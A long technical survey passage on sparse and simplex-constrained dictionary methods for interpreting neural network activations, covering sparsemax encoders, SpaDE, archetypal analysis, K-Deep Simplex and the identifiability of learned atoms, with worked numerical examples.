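Even if the hypothesis is true, the groups may not be identifiable from one layer's activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues argue this using the support function of a set, which gives the largest value of u·x over the set for each direction u. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the groups' support functions, so finding the groups means splitting one known function into several unknown ones, which can usually be done in many ways. In their example of a rectangle, the horizontal side from −2 to 2 could be a single segment, the sum of two segments from −1 to 1, or the sum of one from −1.5 to 1.5 and one from −0.5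 to 0.5.

The proof subtracts support functions, although the difference of two support functions isn't always a support function. The conclusion still holds, because any convex hull P is the Minkowski sum of a copy shrunk to 30% and a copy shrunk to 70%. Other pairs of percentages that add to 100% also work.

These examples only cut a group into smaller parallel pieces. A hexagon shows that the ambiguity can also change what the groups mean. The same hexagon is the Minkowski sum of either set of groups:

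| | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | {(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1)} | 2 |
| Three segments | {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, {(0, 0), (0, 1)} and {(−1, 0), (0, −1)} | 3 |

One researcher would report two concepts with three values each, and another would report three concepts with two values each, so they would disagree even about the number of concepts.

How often each activation occurs can help distinguish the triangles from the segments. Suppose every group always picks a single atom, all atoms are equally likely, and the groups are independent. Then the activation (0, 0) occurs a third of the time with the triangles and a quarter of the time with the segments. This works only because of the added assumptions about frequency and independence, which may not hold for real activations.

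Fel, Wang and colleagues propose using attention weights and the separate outputs of the heads, not just the final activations. For one attention layer, this removes the ambiguity because the weights are the shares in the mixture and the model already computes the value vectors. But each of DINOv2-B's 12 heads then has its own mixture of up to 261 tokens from the same image. Someone would still have to work out which concepts those mixtures represent and account separately for the MLPs' contributions to the residual stream.

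### Shares for regions, free positions inside them

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine shares with unrestricted coefficients in another way. Their method, a Mixture of Factor Analyzers (MFA), models activations as a collection of K regions. Region k has a centre μ_k and ten directions, the columns of a matrix W_k, along which activations in that region vary. The reconstruction is

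x̂ = R₁(μ₁ + W₁y₁) + … + R_K(μ_K + W_K y_K)

The weight R_k is the probability that x came from region k, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The entries of y_k give the position inside the region and can have any size and sign, so they can represent magnitude.

These shares measure uncertainty about which region the activation belongs to, not how much of each centre it contains. For example, two equally common regions on a line might have centres at 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A simplex code over the two centres represents an activation of 4 as (0.6, 0.4). MFA gives the nearer region a weight of 0.99995 and represents the activation's distance of 4 from that centre as its position within the region.

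Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and tested whether a few components could isolate a variable, such as the continent of a city, well enough to change the model's answer about it. On Gemma, MFA scored 85.7 for continents, compared with 71.7 for an SAE. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the scores were 80.2 and 64.9. Restricting MFA to the centres made no difference for continents but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. Shares of regions were therefore enough to isolate the continent, but the multiple-choice variable also required the free positions.

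They also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA reconstruction, weighted by length, and 29% of an SAE reconstruction. The two figures come from different tests. Annotators judged an MFA position interpretable if nearby activations shared a theme, while an SAE feature counted as interpretable only if its existing description matched the text.

MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region, so it fits poorly when an activation is a sum of several things. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues built artificial data by summing points from a few known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and measured how much of each shape's variance a method recovered. MFA recovered 38% and a TopK SAE 53%. Adding MFA's regions together without the sum-to-one weights raised its recovery to 88%.

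Their method keeps the groups but drops the simplex constraint. Each group is a small set of directions with coefficients of either sign, and only the k groups with the largest contributions stay active. The method recovered 93% to 97% on the artificial data, although those data follow its assumptions. On real activations from DINOv3, groups of two to four directions also gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The evidence is now better for grouping atoms than for making each group's coefficients sum to one. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) continues this approach, using objects in images as stand-ins for concepts.

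### Simplex-shaped sets in language models

The best case for sum-to-one coefficients inside a group is a network that tracks probabilities. Suppose a hidden process with three states produces the text. A reader can assign a probability to each state, and these three probabilities, which sum to one, define a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on such processes and found that a linear projection of the residual stream closely reproduced the predicted pattern of points.

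*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) extended this to several processes at once. Its data combined five independent processes into single tokens, so nothing in a token showed that there were five. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track the processes separately, at two dimensions each. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with the 135 expected if the network tracked every combination. A linear map could recover each process's predicted pattern.

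This is close to a Minkowski sum of small simplices, although only three of the five processes have ordinary hidden states and so give triangles. Separate mixtures lose information when the processes depend on each other in ways that the tokens don't reveal. If two hidden switches are always both on or both off, giving each a separate 0.5 probability of being on doesn't record that they always match. Shai and colleagues found that transformers favoured separate mixtures early in training even when this made their predictions worse.

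Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises work by Park and colleagues in which a category such as "animal" corresponds to the polytope spanned by the vectors of its members, typically a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites related findings that classifiers place their categories at the corners of a simplex in the final layer. But the shape of the corners alone doesn't show that activations between them are mixtures, because a few dozen vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form a simplex.

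Levinson (2026) looked for such mixtures in Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson clustered the atoms of an ordinary SAE by direction, fitted a neural version of archetypal analysis to each cluster's contribution, and kept 13 clusters that seemed to have three or four corners. Several atoms can appear to form a triangle just by covering different parts of it, so Levinson tested whether the shares predicted the next token better than the best single atom did. Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three control clusters did.

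Levinson calls this preliminary. Two coordinates of almost any kind might beat a single atom, so a stricter test would compare the shares with the strengths of all the cluster's atoms together. The procedure is still useful to someone who hasn't chosen between the two rules, because it starts from nonnegative codes and then looks for mixtures one group at a time.

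## Computing the coefficients for a given dictionary

For a fixed dictionary, searching for the permitted coefficients that minimize each activation's squared error is accurate but slow. An SAE's encoder computes coefficients in one pass, but usually only approximates that solution.

### Solving for the best code

Under the orthant rule, the search is a nonnegative least squares problem: minimise ‖x − Dz‖² over all codes with no negative entry. Under the simplex rule, the entries must also sum to one. Neither problem has a general formula, but it is easy to check whether a proposed code is the best one. With e = x − Dz as the error, the conditions are:

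| Rule | Atoms with a positive coefficient | Atoms with coefficient zero |
|---|---|---|
| Orthant | dᵢ·e = 0 | dᵢ·e ≤ 0 |
| Simplex | dᵢ·e = c, the same number for all | dᵢ·e ≤ c |

Under the orthant rule, dᵢ·e cannot be positive at the best code, because using more of atom i would then reduce the error. Under the simplex rule, using more of one atom means using less of another, so only differences between the atoms' inner products with e matter. For the atoms (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation (3, 1), the best simplex code is (0.9, 0.1), which leaves the error e = (0.3, 0.9). Both atoms have an inner product of 0.9 with e, so shifting weight between them cannot reduce the error.

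Solving without constraints and then replacing negative coefficients with zero may not give the best nonnegative coefficients. For example, take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1, −0.4). The unconstrained coefficients are (1.3, −0.5), and clipping them to (1.3, 0) gives a squared error of 0.25. The best nonnegative coefficients are (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.16, because the first coefficient no longer compensates for a negative second one. Standard solvers therefore refit the remaining coefficients after setting some to zero, and repeat until the conditions in the table hold.

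Clipping is still a good starting point. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with about 25 named concepts per class. For each new image, its method clips the unconstrained solution and can then improve it with small nonnegative steps. The formula for the unconstrained solution inverts DᵀD, so it doesn't work when the dictionary has more atoms than the activation has entries, as most SAE dictionaries do.

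Large dictionaries also allow ties, where different codes give the same activation. For example, (1, 1) could be either a date or a French legal text. The sum-to-one rule excludes the French legal text, because its coefficients total 2, but it doesn't prevent all ties. If the atoms are the four corners of a square, an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners gives the centre. A solver needs another criterion, such as a sparsity penalty, to choose between tied codes.

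### One extra entry connects the two problems

Remote-sensing researchers have a simple way to solve the simplex problem with software for the orthant problem. Heinz and Chang (2001), in *Fully Constrained Least Squares Linear Spectral Mixture Analysis Method for Material Quantification*, add one entry to the data and to every atom so that the sum of the coefficients becomes part of the fit. In its simplest form, the extra entry is a constant δ. The activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, δ), and the atoms become (3, 0, δ) and (0, 1, δ). The squared error is then

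‖x − Dz‖² + δ²(1 − z₁ − … − z_s)²

The second term penalises any total other than one, and δ sets how heavily:

| δ | Best nonnegative code | Total | Squared error on (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.53) | 1.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 | (0.90, 0.11) | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Very large | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 |

As δ grows, the code moves from the orthant solution to the simplex solution. Most of the change is in the shorter atom's coefficient, because reducing it adds less squared error. At intermediate values of δ, such as δ = 1, the coefficients are hard to interpret because they are neither plain strengths nor shares of a fixed total.

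Anyone borrowing code from this field should check whether a small δ enforces the sum-to-one constraint strictly or loosely. In *Effects of Unsupervised Fully Constrained Least Squares Linear Spectral Mixture Analysis Method*, Luo, Gong and Pan multiply the data and atoms by δ = 0.00001, then append a 1 to each vector. This amounts to appending 100,000 to the original vectors, so a small δ enforces the constraint strictly.

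A constant this large can cause rounding errors. Solvers often compute the inner products of the atoms, and the inner product of (3, 0, 100,000) with itself is 10,000,000,009. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to 10,000,000,000, which loses the 9 contributed by the original atom (3, 0). A smaller constant or 64-bit arithmetic avoids the problem.

### When the brightness varies

A simpler approach is to solve the orthant problem and divide the coefficients by their sum. Heinz and Chang advise against this because it imposes the two constraints one after the other and so doesn't minimize the error. In the running example, it turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 2.5 instead of the minimum of 0.9.

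Whether the larger error matters depends on what produced the data. In remote sensing, the shares are the proportions of materials in a pixel, but sunlight and terrain also affect the pixel's brightness. Suppose a pixel is half one material and half another, with reference spectra (3, 0) and (0, 1), and is twice as bright as the references. Its spectrum is 2 × (1.5, 0.5) = (3, 1). Dividing the nonnegative coefficients (1, 1) by their total gives the correct shares, (0.5, 0.5), while the least-squares simplex code is (0.9, 0.1), which overstates the first material's share.

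*Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (Drumetz, Chanussot and colleagues, 2019) drops the sum-to-one constraint during fitting when brightness varies. The method solves the nonnegative problem, takes the sum of the coefficients as the pixel's brightness, and divides by it to get each material's share. This works only if one brightness factor applies to the whole pixel. If each material has its own factor, the data determine only the product of its factor and its share, and separating the two requires further assumptions.

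Another option is to treat shade as a material, as Heinz and Chang do for one of their images. A shade atom is close to the zero vector, so its coefficient can bring the sum to one for a dark pixel without adding much brightness, much as a zero atom does for a weak activation. It can't account for a pixel that is brighter than the references. Some researchers also relax the sum-to-one constraint because their dictionary may lack a material, but Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, say it is unclear whether this is better than counting the missing part as error.

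In neural networks, a longer activation vector may contain the same mixture as a shorter one, at a larger scale. If so, fitting nonnegative coefficients first and then dividing them by their sum gives the right proportions. Constraining the coefficients to sum to one during the fit would treat a difference in scale as a difference in the mixture.

### From repeated steps to one pass

A method called projected gradient descent solves both problems and also shows where the usual encoders come from. It repeats two operations:

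1. Move the code in the direction that reduces the squared error, from z to v = z + γDᵀ(x − Dz), where γ is a small step size.
2. Replace v with the nearest permitted code.

Only the second operation depends on the rule. It is ReLU for the orthant, sparsemax for the simplex, and TopK for codes with at most k nonzero entries. With TopK, the method may stop at a code that is not the best. In the running example, the simplex version with γ = 1/9, starting from zero, gives (0.94, 0.06), (0.92, 0.08) and (0.91, 0.09) in its first three steps and approaches (0.9, 0.1).

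Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) point out in *Reframing Neural Networks* that a one-layer network is equivalent to stopping after the first step. Starting from zero with γ = 1, that step gives ReLU(Dᵀx), the output of a ReLU encoder whose weights are the atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, this is already the exact solution.

When atoms overlap, a single step counts the same part of the activation more than once. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the activation (1, 0), one step gives the code (1, 0.8), which reconstructs the activation as (1.64, 0.48). The exact code is (1, 0). Further steps remove the second atom from the code because the first already accounts for the activation, an effect known as explaining away. In an example from Murdock and colleagues, the one-step code has many more nonzero entries than the exact one.

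An SAE can reduce this problem by learning encoder weights that differ from its atoms. For these two atoms, the encoder rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) give the correct code for any nonnegative combination. But when there are more atoms than activation entries, no encoder matrix can fully invert the dictionary, and a one-pass code is generally an approximation.

Hindupur and colleagues use the second operation to classify SAEs. Here v stands for the scores that the encoder computes before applying g. They write JumpReLU as a shifted ReLU plus a step function because it is not a single projection. The projection finds the code nearest to the scores, which can differ from the code that best reconstructs the activation. Training has to produce scores for which the two codes are close.

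### Sparsemax

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax as an alternative to softmax, which attention heads use. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so softmax would give every dictionary atom a positive coefficient. Setting small coefficients to zero afterwards would make the code sparse, but the remaining coefficients would need rescaling to sum to one.

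Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

zᵢ = max(vᵢ − τ, 0)

It chooses τ so that the code sums to one. ReLU with a negative bias also subtracts something from each score, but its bias is the same for every activation. Sparsemax computes a new τ each time, in three steps:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the first k scores.
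3. Set τ to the sum of the first k scores, minus 1, divided by k.

For the sorted scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1, −0.5), the condition holds at k = 2 because 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 is greater than 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. It fails at k = 3, where 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 is less than 2.2, and also at k = 4. So k = 2 and τ = (2.1 − 1)/2 = 0.55, which gives the code (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Softmax would give (0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08).

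Sorting is fast enough for large dictionaries, and other methods have running times that grow linearly with the number of atoms. The gradients are also simple. If k atoms are active and the score of one rises slightly, its coefficient rises by 1 − 1/k times the increase, and each of the other active coefficients falls by 1/k times the increase. In the example, raising the first score by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Small changes to the score of an atom well below the threshold don't affect the coefficients, so the encoder gets no training signal for that atom from this activation.

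Multiplying all the scores by the same number affects sparsemax and ReLU very differently:

| Scores | ReLU | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9, 0.1, −0.5) | (1.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) |
| Ten times larger | (12, 9, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Ten times smaller | (0.12, 0.09, 0.01, 0) | (0.33, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16) |

ReLU keeps the same three atoms active and scales their coefficients. Sparsemax goes from one active atom to all four, including the one with a negative score. Martins and Astudillo prove that the top atom gets a coefficient of 1 once its score leads the next by at least 1. The lead here is 0.3, so multiplying the scores by 3.4 is enough to reach that point. They also prove that adding the same number to every score leaves the coefficients unchanged. Lowering all the encoder biases by the same amount therefore has no effect on a sparsemax code, though it makes a ReLU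 code sparser.

Under sparsemax, the size of the scores determines how sparse the code is. If an encoder without biases receives an activation ten times as long, its scores are ten times as large, and the code may shrink to a single atom. A researcher could mistake this for a sign that the input is simpler. Scaling activations to a common length first removes the effect but also removes the information in their length.

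### SpaDE's encoder

SpaDE gives each atom a prototype wᵢ, a learned point in activation space. The score is the squared distance from the activation to the prototype, with a minus sign so that near prototypes score higher:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − w_s‖²)

The number λ is an inverse temperature, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. Hindupur and colleagues learn λ with the other weights and keep it nonnegative. In their synthetic experiments, λ starts at 1 divided by twice the number of activation entries, or about 0.004 for 128 entries.

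Suppose there are prototypes at 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and the atoms are at the same points. For the activation 4, λ has this effect:

| λ | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (0.42, 0.40, 0.18) | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 4 |
| 0.05 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Only the middle value gives the correct shares. It equals 1 divided by the squared spacing of the prototypes, so prototypes 20 apart would need λ = 0.0025. SpaDE uses a single λ for the whole dictionary, which cannot suit densely and sparsely covered regions equally well. Its atoms start at the prototypes but can move away during training, which can correct part of the error.

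Another way to write the encoder shows what it optimises. SpaDE's code is the point of the simplex that minimises

z₁‖x − w₁‖² + … + z_s‖x − w_s‖² + (z₁² + … + z_s²)/(2λ)

The distances favour the nearest prototype, while the last term favours spreading the share evenly across the prototypes. The formula doesn't include reconstruction error, so the accuracy of the codes depends on where training puts the prototypes and atoms.

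The squared distances suggest a curved function of x, but Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder is exactly piecewise linear. If m atoms are active, and w̄ and q̄ are the averages of their prototypes and of their prototypes' squared lengths, then

zᵢ = ReLU(2λ(wᵢ − w̄)·x − λ(‖wᵢ‖² − q̄) + 1/m)

With prototypes 0 and 10 active and λ = 0.01, the second share is 0.1x − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1x, or 0.4 at x = 4. The weights and bias stay the same until a prototype becomes active or inactive.

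The formula is linear because the curved part of every score is the same. Expanding the square gives

−λ‖x − wᵢ‖² = 2λwᵢ·x − λ‖wᵢ‖² − λ‖x‖²

and sparsemax ignores the last term, which all atoms share. What remains is an ordinary linear encoder with weights 2λwᵢ and bias −λ‖wᵢ‖². Hindupur and colleagues say that distances make the encoder more flexible than a linear transformation. That is true if the linear encoder has no biases, but a sparsemax encoder with free weights and biases can compute every code that SpaDE can. What the distances add is a restriction that ties each atom's bias to its weights, so that a researcher can read the weights as a location.

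### Where each atom is active

The receptive field of an atom is the set of activations for which its coefficient is positive. For ReLU and JumpReLU, it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If an atom becomes active at 5 on a line and its score keeps rising, it is also active at 50. Such an atom can't be active only for a concept that lies between two others on the line, because any half-space that contains the middle concept also contains at least one of its neighbours.

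With TopK, an atom's field also depends on the other atoms' scores. Without an encoder bias, multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which scores are largest, so the field is a set of directions, and TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length. Hindupur and colleagues describe these fields as unions of pyramids with tips at the origin, or at the bias if the encoder subtracts one first.

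SpaDE's fields are local. In the example with λ = 0.01, the share of the atom with its prototype at 10 rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 10, then falls back to 0 at x = 20. The atom is inactive everywhere else. In more dimensions, each field is a union of convex regions with flat sides near the prototype. Such fields can separate concepts that differ only in length. Hindupur and colleagues chose this design for concepts that a half-space cannot isolate.

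Not every field can be bounded, though, because the shares must sum to one and so at least one atom is active wherever the activation lies. In the example, the activations 30 and 3,000 both get the code (0, 0, 1), although the prototype is at 20. With ReLU, the code for an unfamiliar activation can be all zeros, so a researcher can tell that no atom matched. A researcher using SpaDE should check the distance to the active prototypes before trusting a large share.

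### The cross-attention encoder

The Sparsemax SAE borrows the form of an attention head. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* treats the activation as the query and computes the keys and values from a learned set of concept vectors c₁, …, c_s. With three learned square matrices and n entries in the activation, the calculation is:

- query: q = W_Qᵀx
- key of concept i: kᵢ = W_Kᵀcᵢ
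- value of concept i: dᵢ = W_Vᵀcᵢ
- code: z = sparsemax(q·k₁/√n, …, q·k_s/√n)
- reconstruction: x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_s d_s

The atoms in the reconstruction are the values dᵢ, not the concept vectors cᵢ, so someone inspecting the dictionary should first multiply the concept vectors by W_Vᵀ. After training, the keys and values are the same for every activation, so the model reduces to a linear encoder, sparsemax and a fixed dictionary.

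Unlike an ordinary SAE, which learns each atom and its encoder weights separately, it derives both from the same cᵢ. This nearly halves the number of weights. For the paper's image dictionary, with 49,152 concepts and 768-entry activations, two separate matrices would need about 75 million weights, compared with about 40 million for one set of concept vectors and three square matrices. However, sharing cᵢ makes it harder to adjust an atom's encoder weights without also changing the atom.

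Sparsemax also removes the need to choose k or a penalty weight. The paper's model is trained on reconstruction error alone and has an average of 24 active concepts per sample on ImageNet. The paper attributes differences in this number to the complexity of the samples, because an image with many concepts should have many similar scores and therefore more active atoms.

The number of active atoms could also reflect the activation's length rather than its complexity. The formula has no bias term, so the scores grow in proportion to that length. Doubling an activation doubles the gaps between its scores, which either reduces the number of active atoms or leaves it unchanged. An activation of zero would give all 49,152 atoms equal shares. Before treating the number of active atoms as a measure of complexity, a researcher should compare activations of similar length, or rescale one activation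 and see how much the number changes.

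## Learning the dictionary and checking that it is reproducible

Encoders and solvers need a dictionary. Learning one means choosing its atoms and the codes together. Two training runs on the same activations can produce different atoms, so a researcher who labels the atoms from one run may find that half of them have no counterpart in the next.

The columns of a matrix X are N activations, and the columns of Z are their codes. Under both rules, learning minimises ‖X − DZ‖², the squared error summed over all activations. Finding the codes for fixed atoms is a convex problem, and so is finding the atoms for fixed codes, but finding both together is not. The classical methods alternate between the two steps, and the solution they reach can depend on the starting point.

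### Semi-nonnegative factorization

Residual-stream activations have negative entries, which rules out NMF. Semi-nonnegative factorization lets the atoms have entries of either sign and keeps the codes nonnegative. It repeats two steps:

1. Fix the atoms and find the best nonnegative code for each activation.
2. Fix the codes and set D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, the ordinary least-squares solution.

Take the activations (2, 1) and (4, −1), a single atom, and starting codes of 1 and 2. The second step gives the atom

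(1·(2, 1) + 2·(4, −1)) / (1² + 2²) = (2, −0.2)

with a squared error of 1.80. Refitting the codes changes them to 0.94 and 2.03 and lowers the error to 1.78. Neither step can raise the error. The scale of each atom stays free, so the researcher normalises the atoms to length one afterwards.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) trained this method by gradient descent with an L1 penalty and compared it with SAEs on DINOv2. With 2,000 atoms and 90% of coefficients at zero, it explained 67% of the variance, while a TopK SAE explained 90%. Both methods use nonnegative codes and unrestricted atoms, so the gap must come from how they enforce sparsity and how well the training worked.

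### Archetypal analysis

Cutler and Breiman developed archetypal analysis while working on simulations of ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating one day often took a day of computing, so researchers needed a few prototypical days to stand for the rest (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*).

Both the codes and the atoms are mixtures, so D = XB, where every column of B is nonnegative and sums to one. Learning minimises

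‖X − XBZ‖²

The code step solves the simplex least-squares problem from the previous section. The atom step updates one archetype at a time by subtracting what the others contribute and finding the mixture of data points that best fits the remainder.

With a single archetype, the best choice is the mean of the data. With two or more, some best solution has all of them on the boundary of the data's convex hull, which makes the method sensitive to outliers. For the activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the best two archetypes are 0 and 3. If we add an activation at 10, the second archetype moves to 10, and its share of the activation 3 drops from 1 to 0.3. The very long activation of a prompt's first token could have the same effect, which is another reason to exclude it.

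The other obstacle is the size of B, which holds one weight for every pair of atom and data point, or about 400 billion weights for 4,096 atoms and 100 million activations. Alcacer and colleagues describe several ways to shrink the data first, such as sampling points with probability proportional to their squared distance from the mean.

### K-Deep Simplex

Archetypes sit at the edge of the data, so a typical activation in the middle is a mixture of distant atoms. Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues (2023), in *K-Deep Simplex*, keep the sum-to-one codes, let the atoms lie anywhere, and add a penalty that favours nearby atoms. For one activation, the objective is

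‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁‖x − d₁‖² + … + z_s‖x − d_s‖²)

To see what the penalty measures, write x̂ = Dz and split x − dᵢ into (x − x̂) + (x̂ − dᵢ). Expanding the squares gives

Σ zᵢ‖x − dᵢ‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² Σ zᵢ + 2(x − x̂)·Σ zᵢ(x̂ − dᵢ) + Σ zᵢ‖x̂ − dᵢ‖²

When the shares sum to one, the first sum on the right is 1. The middle term disappears, because Σ zᵢx̂ and Σ zᵢdᵢ both equal x̂. What remains is

Σ zᵢ‖x − dᵢ‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ − x̂‖²

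The penalty is therefore the squared error plus the spread of the atoms used, meaning their weighted variance around the reconstruction. For the point 0.5 and two atoms with equal shares:

| Atoms | Reconstruction | Squared error | Spread | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The identity fails for ordinary strengths. An all-zero code has a penalty of 0, but its squared error for the point 0.5 is 0.25. Under the orthant rule, the same penalty would reward all-zero codes.

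Tasissa and colleagues use a related identity to show which atoms the penalty selects when the reconstruction is exact. For any point c,

Σ zᵢ‖x − dᵢ‖² = Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ − c‖² − ‖x − c‖²

In the plane, suppose x lies in a triangle formed by three atoms, and no other atom lies on or inside the circle through them, which has centre c. The three corners are equally far from c and every other atom is farther away, so any code that uses another atom has a higher penalty, and the best code uses only the three corners. With n entries per activation, the same argument limits the best code to n + 1 atoms. The argument does not apply to the earlier example of a square's centre, because all four corners lie on one circle.

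For fixed codes, the best atoms have a closed form:

D = (1 + λ)XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λU)⁻¹

Here U is a diagonal matrix that holds each atom's total share across the data. With λ = 0, this is the atom step of semi-nonnegative factorization. As λ grows, each atom moves towards the weighted average of the activations that use it, as in k-means clustering. Suppose the activations 1 and 3 have the codes (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75):

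| λ | Atoms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 4 |
| 1 | 1.2 and 2.8 |
| Very large | 1.5 and 2.5 |

For a given set of codes and any positive λ, the solution is unique as long as every atom is in use, but other codes may give a different solution. On about 35,000 images of five handwritten digits, Tasissa and colleagues learned 500 atoms and rebuilt most images from at most five of them. Clustering the images by their codes grouped them by digit with 99% accuracy.

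*Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices* (2014) makes the shares sparse in another way, by projecting each data point onto the boundary of the atoms' convex hull. Only the corners of one face then get a positive share.

### What the data leave undecided

If a cloud of activations in the plane lies inside a triangle whose corners are three atoms, sum-to-one codes reconstruct every point exactly. Any other triangle that contains the cloud also gives zero squared error, but each activation's shares of the three atoms can differ. For example, an activation with shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one triangle has shares of about (0.57, 0.22, 0.22) in a triangle twice as large around the same centre.

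The orthant rule has the same problem in one more dimension. Three atoms in three-dimensional space span a cone, and a plane that cuts across the cone meets it in a triangle enclosing that slice of the data. Any wider cone that contains this one also fits the data. Setting each atom's length to one doesn't rule out the wider cones, because the atoms can still point in different directions.

An L1 penalty helps here because wide cones require large coefficients. If two unit-length atoms lie 10 degrees on either side of (1, 0), their coefficients must sum to 1.02 to rebuild it. If the atoms lie 80 degrees on either side, the coefficients must sum to 5.76, because most of each atom cancels against the other.

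Archetypal analysis excludes the larger triangles by requiring the atoms to be mixtures of data points. Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, went further and claimed for it the uniqueness of the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. Alcacer and colleagues give the theorem from Mørup and Hansen's later work. It has two conditions:

- Each archetype draws on some data point that no other archetype uses.
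- For each archetype, some activation has a positive share of that archetype alone.

Replacing the codes Z with MZ and the mixing weights B with BM⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The first condition means that M⁻¹ can have no negative entries, and the second means the same for M. When the weights must sum to one, M can only renumber the archetypes.

This rules out a second description of the same reconstructions, but a different set of reconstructions may fit the activations equally well. For example, if the activations are the six corners of a regular hexagon, rotating the best three archetypes by 60 degrees gives three different archetypes with the same total error. Alcacer and colleagues list local minima and non-uniqueness among the method's limitations.

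### Pure examples and the smallest triangle

Research on sum-to-one factorization, much of it from remote sensing, offers two main ways to single out the true atoms.

The simpler one needs pure examples, which are activations that consist of only one atom. If every atom has a pure example and no atom is a mixture of the others, the atoms are the corners of the data's convex hull, so an algorithm can search for them among the data points. Under the orthant rule, pure examples determine the edges of the cone, and therefore the atoms' directions.

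If the data contain no pure examples, one can look for the triangle of smallest area that contains all the data, or the simplex of smallest volume in higher dimensions. Alcacer and colleagues describe these methods as enclosing the data from the outside, while archetypal analysis approaches the same shape from the inside. The smallest triangle is the true one only if the data reach far enough towards its corners.

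Suppose the true atoms form an equilateral triangle and the activations fill the part of it where no share exceeds a limit a. The limit cuts off the three corners. Extending the three cuts until they meet gives a second, upside-down triangle that also contains all the data, with sides 3a − 1 times as long as those of the true one:

| Largest share in the data | Second triangle's sides, relative to the true ones | Smaller triangle |
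|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | The true one |
| 2/3 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | The wrong one |

When the true shares are limited to 0.8, the smallest triangle recovers the true atoms. Archetypal analysis can't, because its archetypes must stay inside the data. With a limit of 0.6, the smallest triangle still fits the data perfectly, but all three of its atoms are wrong. Nobody knows the largest true share in a real network, so researchers can't check which case applies.

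These basic results don't cover SAE dictionaries, which have too many atoms. A simplex in n dimensions has at most n + 1 corners, and some theorems set a stricter limit. Tasissa and colleagues note that one recovery result for sum-to-one factorization assumes linearly independent atoms, which allows at most n of them. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same limit to prove that the best code is unique. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms for activations with 768 entries far exceeds these limits, so no simple comparison of volumes can pick out the right atoms. Theorems for larger dictionaries exist, but they assume that the true codes are sparse. In practice, researchers have to train more than once and compare the resulting dictionaries.

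### What an archetypal SAE constrains

Despite its name, the archetypal SAE applies the sum-to-one rule only to its atoms, and its codes are ordinary strengths:

| Method | Atoms | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | Anywhere | Strengths |
| Convex NMF | Mixtures of data points | Strengths |
| K-Deep Simplex | Anywhere | Shares |
| Archetypal analysis | Mixtures of data points | Shares |
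| Archetypal SAE | Mixtures of cluster centres | Strengths |

Among the older methods, it is therefore most similar to convex NMF, not archetypal analysis. To keep the number of weights manageable, Fel and colleagues first reduce the activations to 32,000 k-means cluster centres, then build each atom as a weighted average of those centres. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a small distance δ away from its average.

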